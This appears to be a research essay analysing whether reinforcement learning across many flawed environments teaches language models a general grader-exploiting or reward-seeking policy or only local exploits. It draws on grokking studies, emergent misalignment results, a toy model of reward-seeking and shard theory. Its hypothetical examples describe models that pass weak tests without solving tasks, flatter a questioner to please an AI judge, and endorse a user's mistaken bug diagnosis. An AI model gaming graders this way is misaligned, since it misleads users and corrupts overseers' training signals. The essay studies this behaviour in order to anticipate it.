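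Carlsmith's estimate is an upper limit on how much simplicity training could gain by choosing the simplest schemer's goal over an ordinary goal that also earns maximum reward. He presents it as an intuition pump and doubts that anyone should rely on the picture of pointers and addresses. He also questions whether such models differ only in their goals, since the reasoning from a goal to good performance may need its own parameters.

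Short pointers make the general grader-exploiting policy simpler to specify. In the last section's example, a goal of getting reward took 30 more bits to specify than the instruction it replaced. That difference might be close to zero if the model can point to "whatever the grader rewards". But a pointer to "what the user asked for" should be about as short, so simplicity gives little reason to expect either goal over the other.

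Local exploits also need few additional parameters, because training may only need to connect a trick the model knows from pretraining to the situations that trigger it. Suppose it takes 50 parameters to select a trick and another 50 to specify its trigger. A hundred such tricks take 10,000 parameters, which is one hundred-millionth of a trillion-parameter model. If training favours compact policies only because they free up capacity, it puts almost no pressure on the model to replace these tricks with something more compact.

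A bias of the kind found in random networks could give the same difference a much larger effect. If each extra bit halves the probability that training ends at a policy, a difference of 50 bits makes the simpler policy about a million billion times more probable. Judging how much the saving matters therefore also requires some measurement of how steeply training penalises complexity.

### Small steps and early habits

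Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions that ignore the path gradient descent takes to a policy. In his deliberately silly example, "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal available. If only the simplicity of the final policy mattered, training should produce models with that goal even if every training task was about collecting gold coins. He finds it more natural to expect goals with some connection to what training rewarded.

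Applied to exploits, the path objection is that training may settle on local exploits first, because they raise reward immediately and a search for flaws may not. The search may even lower reward at first, because a model that has half learned it will sometimes attempt a clumsy exploit and fail a test that honest work would have passed. If developers also add checks that catch clumsy cheating, the half-learned search scores worse than no search, and gradient descent moves the model away from it.

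This obstacle is less serious if the component skills are useful for other reasons. Reading a test file carefully and working out what a reader wants both help with honest work, so training can build these skills before the model uses them to exploit anything. The model would then need to make only a small change in how it uses them.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, discusses small examples of what agents learn when several goals fit their training. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and made no attempt to pick it up. "Go to the end" is a simpler goal than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post suggests, without having tested it, that simpler goals occupy a larger volume of the space of possible weights, which would make them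 easier for training to find. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than the properties of the final solution. The CoinRun result fits both explanations, because running to the end is presumably also easier to learn first.

In another example from the post, an agent replaced a simple rule with a more complicated one because the new rule earned more reward. The agent was rewarded for chopping trees in a small grid world where trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. It first chopped any tree it found, and later learned to chop only when more than six remained. If a local exploit already gets full marks, switching to a general policy can't earn more, so something other than reward would have to move the network towards one.

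### A list of sums and a rule for adding

Two papers from 2023 build on earlier work suggesting that networks learn a general rule once they train on enough cases. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples but gets new ones wrong, and much later starts getting the new ones right too. This matters for the path objection because the network abandons a memorised list that already gets every training example right.

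In Varma and colleagues' main task, a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs. It can store each answer separately or learn a trigonometric procedure that works for every pair. Varma and colleagues call the parts of a network that carry out such a method a circuit.

A network that gets every training example right can still reduce its loss, the error that training minimises, by becoming more confident. It does so by increasing the logit of the right answer, which is the raw score it computes before converting scores to probabilities. Bigger logits normally require bigger weights, and training also penalises those through a term called weight decay:

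$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two circuits both give right answers, training gradually shifts towards the one that produces larger logits for the same norm. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient, and they measure simplicity by efficiency rather than program length. However, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the norm of the weights works as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

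A memorising circuit has to grow with every new example, so its efficiency falls as the training set gets larger, while the general circuit handles new examples without any change. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Above that size, the network should eventually rely on the general circuit, even if it learns that circuit later than the memorising one.

The experiments support this. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger norm to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, while networks using the general circuit did not. Varma and colleagues then continued training networks that had learned to add perfectly, using only part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on new sums fell to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not change this threshold, as the theory predicts. In 200 further runs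 with datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six networks ended with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) extends the idea of a critical size from modular addition to two collections of written reviews, IMDB and Yelp. Below that size, its small transformers could only memorise. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.)

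The result closely matches the compression argument if a memorised sum stands for a local exploit and the adding procedure stands for a general grader-exploiting policy. It also points to a force that could keep acting after a model has learned exploits that earn full reward. The collapse on smaller datasets suggests that a model with the general policy might return to a few local exploits if a developer repaired most of the graders and kept training for long enough.

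The comparison has a serious weakness. Varma and colleagues' explanation assumes that there are no circuits in between the memorising and the general ones, a limitation they acknowledge when they discuss realistic settings. A toolkit is an intermediate solution of this kind, and in the worked example it captured most of the saving. A general exploiting policy may also have to store details of each grader, whereas the adding procedure needs no extra information about each new sum. In reinforcement learning, the model has to come across an exploit before training can reinforce it, whereas the network learning to add receives the right answer to every training sum.

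Grokking also sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and speculate that gradient descent has another effect that acts in the same direction as weight decay.

### How many tasks it takes

The other 2023 paper varies the number of distinct tasks, which is closer to counting hackable environments. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers to predict numbers from examples. Each task has a hidden list of eight coefficients, $\mathbf{w}$. The transformer sees up to 16 examples in which an input $\mathbf{x}$ comes with an output

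$$y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \text{noise},$$

and after each example it has to predict the output for the next input. Its weights don't change while it does this, so it has to infer the task from the examples in front of it.

Training used a fixed set of $M$ coefficient lists. One strategy is to memorise all $M$ lists and predict with an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far. This gives the lowest possible training error. Another is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the coefficients directly from the examples. It does slightly worse on the training tasks, but it also works on tasks that were not in training.

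With up to about 64 training tasks, the main model behaved as if it had memorised them, and did badly on new tasks. As the number grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks moved the model closer to memorisation. Above it, the model moved closer to ridge regression with more training, even though memorisation would have given a lower training error. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

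Raventós and colleagues do not measure how simple either strategy is. They found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which is indirect evidence that simplicity is involved. The threshold also rose to roughly 32,768 tasks with 16 coefficients and 65,536 with 32, so it depends on the kind of task and can't be used to estimate how many exploits a language model would need.

Like a search for flaws, the general formula works out what an unfamiliar task requires instead of recalling a stored answer. But it relies on evidence in the prompt, and there would be no such evidence of a hidden AI judge's arbitrary preference. The regression tasks also all have the same form, so one short formula covers them, while flaws in a test suite and in a human rater's judgement may have little in common. The experiment therefore supports the compression argument most directly for exploits that a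 model could infer from the task by the same method each time.

### When the list comes back

Other work puts a price on the trade between fit and complexity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on the regression task and on two others, one that involves estimating the mix of balls in an urn and one that involves classifying items. In each case they compared the transformer with a memorising strategy $M$ and a general strategy $G$. They model its preference between the two after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks as

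$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\left(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G(D)^\beta\right).$$

A positive $\eta$ favours memorising. $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising strategy fits the training data. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity by writing the strategy out as code and data, compressing it with several programs, and taking the size of the smallest file. This estimate is close to the description length in the compression argument. They fit only the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's behaviour.

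The model predicted that behaviour with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 on the regression task (1 would be a perfect fit). It also explains why, at intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformers learned the general strategy first and later went back to memorising. The general strategy has the advantage early in training because it is simpler. The memorised list fits better, and that counts for more with every step until it outweighs the list's extra complexity.

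This is the opposite order from the addition experiment. The reason seems to be that memorising and adding fit the training sums equally well, so training could favour the more efficient one, while in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues the list fits better. Which order to expect for exploits depends on whether a general policy earns as much reward as the list. If it misses a few quirks that the learned exploits use every time, longer training should favour the list, or at least a general policy with many memorised exploits added.

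Training on more tasks delays the return to memorising, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that training above the threshold only moves a transformer towards the general strategy, because they observed a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. The disagreement may matter little in practice, since under their formula the drift can take almost unlimited time when the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

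The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly complexity lowers a strategy's initial probability. For two hypothetical strategies of 10,000 and 10,050 bits, the shorter one starts out about $10^{15}$ times more probable if $\beta = 1$, but only about 1.2 times more probable if $\beta = 0.5$. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell as they made the transformer's layers wider, and that wider networks memorised more. If this extended to large language models, a slightly shorter description would give a strategy little advantage.

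The evidence on network size is mixed, however. Raventós and colleagues also found that making their smaller transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, but *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger networks needed fewer examples to learn a general solution to modular addition. One possible explanation is again that, in the addition task, using the extra capacity to memorise would fit the data no better than the general solution does. We can't tell from these results whether a larger language model would need more or fewer hackable environments to learn a general policy.

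*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a setting with separate environments. A solution's score is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to correct its errors on the training data, and only the second number grows with the amount of data. In the paper's test, a network judges whether a handwritten digit is above or below 5. The digit's colour offers a crude shortcut, while its shape gives a sounder rule that holds in every environment. Each image also has a small watermark that reveals which environment it came from. The theory predicts that a network uses colour when it has little data, uses shape when it has more, and memorises the watermarks when it has more still. Marty and colleagues report that networks followed this sequence.

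A policy that reads the watermark and then does whatever is rewarded in that environment is very similar to one with local exploits. More training on a fixed set of environments could therefore strengthen local exploits, even when a rule that works everywhere is simpler. Adding new environments counteracts this, because each one adds more watermarks to memorise.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

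The experiments described so far used small networks trained from scratch. Research on emergent misalignment starts from pretrained language models. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly more broadly. For example, a model that learns to give bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It could have learned to do harm only on medical questions, which would fit the training data just as well.

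Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Anna Soligo and colleagues showed the general solution is much easier for training to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. These measures concern the trained network, not the length of a program. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. They found no meaningful case in which one run fitted this advice at least as well as another while doing less harm elsewhere. The schedules may all have led to the same kind of solution, so the test doesn't rule out a narrow one.

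"Give harmful advice" may be simpler for a pretrained model than "give harmful advice about medicine", and "exploit the grader" may be simpler than "exploit the grader in coding tasks", because each narrow policy needs an extra condition. But each of these experiments trains a model on one kind of behaviour, so they can't show what happens as the number of unrelated exploits grows. A model that has become more harmful in general also hasn't necessarily learned to find flaws in graders. Training could make it broadly misaligned by drawing on a concept it already had, without teaching it a new procedure.

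The broad behaviour also weakens on prompts that are less like the fine-tuning data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned language models from several families on examples of insecure code or bad advice, then had an AI judge score the harmfulness of their answers to 822 test prompts. They had first measured how far each prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. For the original models it was close to zero.

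Li and colleagues also found that the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average when they rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content. When they instead instructed a model to act evil, they found no consistent relation to distance. They trained models only with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, so reinforcement learning may behave differently. Still, if exploits generalised in the same way, a model trained on many of them could hack often on tasks that resemble its training and progressively less on tasks further away, with no clear boundary between local and general exploiting.

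## A model of reinforcement learning across many environments

Training could favor a general policy even if it is no simpler than the alternatives because, as *Fitness-Seekers* pointed out, reward reinforces a widely applicable pattern of thought in more circumstances than a narrow one. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) described a scenario in which gaming the oversight system is harder to learn at first than doing the task, but the skill transfers to other environments once a language model has it. With enough training environments, a small initial tendency to game could then compound until it dominates.

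Later in 2026, *Physics of RL* expressed this idea in equations. Its author, who writes as a member of the team behind an anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, asks when training should select for reasoning about reward and when it should select for behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning.

### The equations

The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the language model thinks about how its work will be graded and acts on that. Any other attempt relies on what the post calls local skill. Let $p$ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $a$ the expected reward of such an attempt, and $b$ the expected reward of any other attempt. The language model's expected reward in the environment is then

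$$R = pa + (1-p)b.$$

The difference $a - b$ is the skill gap. It is positive when thinking about the grader helps.

Training changes all three quantities. The post writes each of them as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1. If training moves each underlying number in the direction that increases $R$, the chain rule gives the following equations, which the post may write in a different form:

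$$\frac{dz_p}{dt} = \alpha_p\, p(1-p)(a-b)$$

$$\frac{dz_a}{dt} = \alpha_a\, p\, a(1-a)$$

$$\frac{dz_b}{dt} = \alpha_b\, (1-p)\, b(1-b)$$

The constants $\alpha$ are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity responds to training. In the top equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as the skill gap is positive. In the other two, the language model's skill at each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often it makes that kind of attempt, so a rare kind of reasoning improves slowly.

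With many environments, a change in one also affects the others. The post calls this transfer, and lets the tendency to seek reward, the skill at it and local skill each transfer by a different amount. If $N$ environments are identical and a fraction $c$ of each change carries over to every other environment, the learnability is in effect multiplied by

$$1 + (N-1)c.$$

The toy model does not separate all four kinds of policy. Attempts by a reward-seeker and by a general grader-exploiting policy both count as reward-seeking. Local exploits count as local skill, and a toolkit is local skill that transfers. A high $p$ means the language model often reasons about its grader, but not necessarily that it is cheating.

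### A worked case

The numbers here are invented for illustration and do not come from the post. Suppose that all learnabilities equal 1, that 1% of attempts are reward-seeking ($p = 0.01$), and that these attempts earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.3. The push on the tendency to seek reward is

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.3 \approx 0.003,$$

and the push on local skill is

$$0.99 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.208.$$

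Local skill initially improves 70 times as fast, even though a reward-seeking attempt earns twice as much. In a single environment, local skill passes 0.6 before $p$ rises noticeably above 1%. The skill gap is then negative, and training makes reward-seeking rarer.

Transfer between environments can make up for the slow start of the tendency to seek reward. If this tendency transfers fully and local skill doesn't transfer, the two pushes are equal at 70 environments. If only half of the tendency transfers, they are equal at 139, since $1 + 138 \times 0.5 = 70$.

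The result is very sensitive to the assumption that local skill stays local:

| Transfer of the tendency to seek reward | Transfer of local skill | Environments needed for equal starting pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 70 |
| 50% | 0% | 139 |
| 100% | 1% | 231 |
| 100% | 2% | No number is enough |
| 50% | 1% | No number is enough |

Adding environments strengthens both the push toward reward-seeking and the push toward local skill, if both transfer. When local skill transfers at 2%, the multiplier for reward-seeking is at most 50 times the multiplier for local skill, but this example needs it to be 70 times. A toolkit of reusable exploits would presumably transfer at a much higher rate than 2%, at least among coding tasks. The toolkit is therefore a problem for this argument too, because it lets the language model improve in every environment without thinking about graders.

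### After the start

Two cases with the same starting push on $p$ can end differently, because all three quantities keep changing. Suppose there are 70 environments, and the tendency to seek reward transfers fully but local skill doesn't. If skill at reward-seeking doesn't transfer either, it hardly improves, because so few attempts exercise it. In a numerical solution of the equations, $p$ rises from 1% to a little over 2%, then falls once local skill overtakes skill at reward-seeking. If skill at reward-seeking also transfers fully, $a$ rises together with $b$, the gap between them remains, and $p$ climbs above 90%.

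*Physics of RL* finds two ways for reward-seeking to win in a single environment. It may start out ahead of local skill, which improves too slowly to catch up, or it may start with no advantage but gain one by improving quickly with practice. Under the post's assumptions, adding environments acts like raising the learnabilities, so reward-seeking can win in a large set of environments even if it would lose in each one separately.

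Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* looks more closely at the effect of starting propensities, in a setting with a single task. A language model can complete the task faithfully, hack it or fail. Faithful attempts get an average reward of 0.8, because only 80% of them succeed, and hacking always gets 1. The update to each option is proportional to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. If hacking starts out rare enough, the faithful option becomes more likely first, despite its lower reward. But with exact updates and enough training, the policy always ends at the option with the highest reward.

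That last result depends on the rewards being fixed. In *Physics of RL*, local skill can catch up while reward-seeking is still rare, and once the skill gap has closed, training no longer pushes the policy toward reward-seeking. A low starting propensity only delays hacking in Geodesic's model, but in the multi-environment model that delay can keep reward-seeking from taking over. Which model better matches a real training run depends on whether ordinary attempts can eventually earn as much as exploits. Where an answer key is wrong, honest work can never earn as much as general reward-seeking, though an exploit specific to that environment might.

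Real training also works from samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point sometimes ended at different solutions, depending on which attempts were sampled in the first few updates. Sampling should also matter when reward-seeking is rare. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking and each group contains 16 attempts, about 85% of groups will have no reward-seeking attempt. The smooth equations give the average push, which in practice would come from a minority of groups. Many environments might make the total push steadier because more groups could contain such an attempt.

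### Critical diversity

*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which the trained language model's average propensity for reward-seeking exceeds a chosen threshold. This number is analogous to the task thresholds in the regression experiments, but it comes from transfer between environments rather than from differences in complexity.

The post's main finding is that critical diversity rises as the starting propensity falls. It plots this relationship for a case with a positive skill gap, good transfer of reward-seeking and almost no transfer of local skill. On logarithmic axes, the boundary is roughly a straight line. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, it wins if there are enough environments.

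The worked case suggests why. With full transfer of reward-seeking and none of local skill, the starting pushes are equal when

$$N = \frac{b(1-b)}{p(a-b)}.$$

For the same rewards as before, this is $0.7/p$, which gives 7 environments for a starting propensity of 10%, 70 for 1%, and 700 for 0.1%. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer could therefore require ten times as many environments. The post's critical diversity is a different quantity because it depends on the end of training.

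Identical environments are unrealistic, so the author also simulated environments that differ. Each had a position in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments weakened with the distance between them. Learnabilities, starting skills and starting propensities varied randomly between environments. The simulations covered up to 10,000 environments, arranged as a bell-shaped cloud in four dimensions, a four-dimensional arrangement with more outliers, or a bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. Critical diversity again rose as the starting propensity fell, with similar slopes for all three arrangements.

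This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the environments being identical. It gives little indication of how many environments a developer would need, because the author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to make its critical diversity a convenient size. The author acknowledges that only the slopes are informative. The simulations also assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

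The first of these assumptions matters a great deal when some environments are hackable and others are clean. Suppose the gap is +0.3 in the half where the grader has a flaw, and −0.1 in the other half, where thinking about the grader only distracts from the task. The average gap is then 0.1. If local skill starts at 0.3 everywhere and reward-seeking transfers fully, the starting pushes are equal at 210 environments instead of 70. If the average gap were negative, transfer would make every further batch of environments push reward-seeking down harder.

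Apollo Research suggests that easily discovered reward hacks would increase the fraction of environments where gaming the oversight increases reward. That is plausible, but a model can also find an easy hack without thinking about the grader, in which case the hack raises $b$ as a local exploit. The skill gap should be largest where a flaw is obvious to a model that reasons about how the task is scored but hard to find otherwise.

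### Where transfer might come from

Whether reward-seeking transfers better than other skills is close to the question that the equations were supposed to answer, and *Physics of RL* assumes the transfer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive transfer from how similar two prompts look to the network. They study honest reasoning, mostly on mathematics, and treat each attempt as the choice of a strategy followed by an answer. In their theory, the probability of strategy $z$ on a new prompt $x'$ after training is

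$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x', x_i)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, the $x_i$ are the training prompts, and $c(x', x_i)$ measures how much the network's features for the new prompt $x'$ overlap with its features for $x_i$. Suppose training makes a strategy ten times as likely on each of five prompts, and each has an overlap of 0.2 with the new prompt. The strategy's weight on the new prompt then grows by a factor of $10^{0.2 \times 5} = 10$. If training reinforces a strategy on only one of the five, its weight grows by a factor of $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. Many weak overlaps can therefore add up to a large advantage for a strategy that works everywhere, and the argument in *Physics of RL* depends on this effect.

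The theory also implies a limit to this effect. A strategy's support on a new prompt is the sum of that prompt's overlaps with the training prompts on which the strategy works. In the long run, only the strategies with the most support remain, and tied strategies keep their original proportions. If a new coding task overlaps only with the coding environments, "write code for the visible tests" and "find out what the grader checks" have equal support. The language model then keeps whichever preference it had before, and training in the other environments makes no difference. Finding out what the grader checks has more support than writing code for the visible tests only on tasks that resemble several kinds of hackable environment. Honest work has just as much support on those tasks if it earns full reward in all of those environments.

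Cheng and colleagues also make the strong assumptions that the network's features stay fixed during training and that the training prompts don't overlap, though they say the analysis extends to features that are only linearly independent. Their experiments with real language models gave less regular results than the formula might suggest. They trained one Qwen model and one Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. If exploits behave in the same way, a critical diversity measured in one language model may not hold for another trained on identical environments.

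They also compared the strategies in 16 answers from the Qwen model before training with those in 16 answers after it, on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits with training concentrating on a few favoured strategies. However, 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier ones. A strategy can be too rare to show up in a small sample and still become common after training, so seeing no reward-seeking before training doesn't establish that $p$ is negligible.

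### Objections

Several commenters on *Physics of RL* questioned what distinguishes reward-seeking from other kinds of reasoning. One considered defining it as the skill that generalises across environments, but rejected this because arithmetic also generalises well. Another agreed and guessed that the same is true of most abstract reasoning skills developers want. Careful reading, planning and checking one's work all help in many environments, so diverse training should strengthen them too. The equations count these as local skills, which is misleading because they can transfer between environments. They matter most in this comparison, since the table above shows how little transfer in local skill is enough to cancel the advantage of reward-seeking.

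The commenter who raised arithmetic also wanted the toy model to include a penalty for acquiring skill. If one general skill can replace many local ones, the penalty would favour it even from a very low starting propensity, because the network would need to acquire less skill for the same performance. If reward-seeking instead requires the local skill anyway, the penalty would disfavour it, because the network could put the same effort into the local skill directly. The equations leave out description length, so they don't address whether a general goal saves more of it than it adds.

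In the equations, $a$ and $b$ are separate, so a language model that becomes a better programmer gets no better at programming when it is thinking about its grader. The author calls this probably quite unrealistic and mentions a variant in which gains in local skill also raise the reward of reward-seeking attempts, but not the other way round. Reward-seeking wins more easily in this variant. In the worked case, local skill overtakes reward-seeking under the original equations, but a reward-seeker that could use everything the model had learned would keep at least some of its lead. I expect this variant is closer to the truth, because the same weights produce the code in both kinds of attempt.

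Either a general drive for reward or a set of drives tied to particular contexts may be easier to learn. One reply in favour of the general drive is that thinking explicitly about reward could lead a language model to explore better strategies and carry lessons from one context to another. But according to the same reply, context-specific drives could quite plausibly make the best strategies in their contexts more salient and easier to learn. For example, a habit of checking edge cases directs attention to something useful in a programming task, while the thought "get a high score" doesn't indicate what to do next.

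The post lists further simplifications. It assumes that contributions from different environments add up and that both kinds of attempt can eventually reach perfect reward. It also assumes that the language model trains on all environments at once, although the author reports that a curriculum of increasing difficulty seems to give qualitatively similar results. Finally, each environment has a single number for the tendency to seek reward, and every attempt is treated as entirely one kind or the other, whereas a real attempt could begin with an ordinary solution and target the grader only after a test fails.

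### What an experiment would have to measure

The author thinks that analysing existing large training runs would be hopelessly difficult and proposes building small ones in which researchers can set the quantities. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the grader helps, then fine-tune a language model to reason this way sometimes, because the habit might never emerge in a small run on its own. Training on one environment at a time would show whether $p$ follows the predicted curve and whether it rises faster when the skill gap is larger. Training on progressively larger sets of environments would test the main prediction, that with more environments, reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting propensity.

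Such an experiment needs at least these quantities:

- the starting propensity $p$ in each environment
- the average reward with and without reasoning about the grader, $a$ and $b$
- how fast each of the three quantities changes with training
- how much of each change appears in environments outside the training set

Task difficulty can bias measurements of $a$ and $b$. If a language model thinks about its grader mainly when it is stuck, its reward-seeking attempts will be mostly on hard tasks and earn less reward, even if the reasoning helps. Comparing them with its other attempts without accounting for difficulty would then underestimate the skill gap. Researchers could avoid this by prompting the model for each kind of reasoning on the same tasks.

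Measuring $p$ is harder because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a language model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Their method of changing those beliefs avoids this problem, but it measures the strength of the effect on a set of tasks rather than the fraction of attempts that are reward-seeking. To test the equations, researchers would need to establish how the two are related.

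Experiments need to measure the transfer of reward-seeking and the transfer of local skill separately, and the second is easy to overlook. If an experiment found that training on 50 hackable environments made a language model reason about graders in a 51st, that alone wouldn't confirm the toy model's explanation. If training also gave the model reusable exploits that worked in the 51st environment without such reasoning, it could still favor a toolkit of exploits over a general grader-exploiting policy as the number of environments grew.

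## The shard account, in which exploits stay local

*Physics of RL* treats reasoning about reward as something training can strengthen, and examines when it will come to dominate the other things training strengthens. The shard account has a similar view of training, but predicts that a model trained on many exploits will end up with many separate habits.

### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument behind this account in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly. Turner argues that reinforcement learning won't usually produce such agents, because reward is a signal that changes the network,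 and this alone doesn't make reward the network's goal. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards of its own attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization is one of these methods.

Turner renames reward the "cognition-updater" to strip the word of its pleasant associations. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the updates strengthen routines such as grabbing rubbish that comes into view. Later the AI learns that the button causes these updates. It could seize the button, but Turner sees no reason why it would, since no update has strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed.

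In 2022, Turner saw no special reason to expect an early agent to think "putting this away will lead to reward", a thought that training would then strengthen. He argued that an agent working in a blue room could just as well think that putting rubbish away will lead to a blue wall, and nobody expects that agent to end up pursuing blue walls.

Turner also argues that it doesn't follow from training selecting agents that get reward that those agents will pursue reward. The same reasoning would apply to everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim for it.

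This reply works best for a single environment. Reaching red objects can stand in for reward in one maze, but not in a maze without them or when writing a sonnet. Each new environment removes some of the features that accompanied reward in all the earlier ones, while the score remains. Turner grants much of this in the essay. He writes that with a broad curriculum, tasks as different as mazes and sonnets may all strengthen reasoning about reward, while each specialised routine is strengthened only in a narrow context. He adds that such training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and he doesn't estimate which outcome is more likely. *Physics of RL* later put the argument about broad curricula into equations.

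The essay originally claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters for exploits because an update raises the probability of a rewarded action through the weights that most affect that probability, which need not be the weights that produced the action. Suppose a model writes code to pass the tests out of habit, while a weak circuit that tracks what the grader checks also slightly favours that code. The update can strengthen both, so reasoning about graders could grow before it has ever determined the model's actions.

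### From reinforcement to shards

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, developed these ideas into a theory of how people come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre CHAI, where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as shards, which are influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and certain contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, become more likely to recur. The person now has a "friendship-shard", which encourages spending time with the friend when they are nearby.

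According to the Alignment Forum's glossary entry on *shard theory*, reinforcing a shard strengthens the circuits that implement it and makes it more likely to trigger again on similar inputs from the rest of the network. Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner picture them as bidding for plans. For example, a shard that formed around drinking juice adds support to plans that lead to juice. According to the glossary entry, shards in a large network may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. A shard can therefore be local, in that few situations activate it, and still be capable of a great deal once active.

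The theory began with people, so its relevance to language models depends on how alike the two kinds of learning are. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Pope argues that they are very alike because both consist mostly of predicting incoming data, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning directing the result. He also cites GPT-4, which was trained to minimise its error in predicting text but, he says, doesn't aim to minimise that error. This example shows that a training signal need not become a goal, but it has limited bearing on exploits. A network that predicts fixed text has almost no way to lower its error except by predicting well, whereas a model in a hackable environment can raise its score without doing the task.

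### Three exploits, three habits

In the running example, a model trains on coding tasks with weak tests, questions scored by an AI judge, and a game with a faulty score counter. Early on, one of its many attempts at a coding task passes by handling only the inputs in the test file, and the update makes such code more likely when a test file is in view. On a judged question, an answer that happens to agree with the questioner's opinion scores higher than the model's other answers, so agreement becomes more likely when a question contains an opinion. In the game, the model repeats the minor event, the points rise, and repetition becomes more likely on similar screens.

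The model never needs to represent that a grader is faulty. After enough updates, it has three shards, each with a trigger that appears in only one of the three environments, so each shard is inactive in the other two. The task with the reference-counting script contains none of these triggers, so the model relies on what it learned from ordinary writing tasks.

The account also predicts that two shards can act at once when their triggers occur together. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix, supplies weak tests, and blames the bug on the wrong function. This activates both the coding shard and the agreement shard, so the model may tailor its code to the tests and also endorse the mistaken diagnosis. A general grader-exploiting policy would gain nothing by endorsing the diagnosis, because the tests score only the code.

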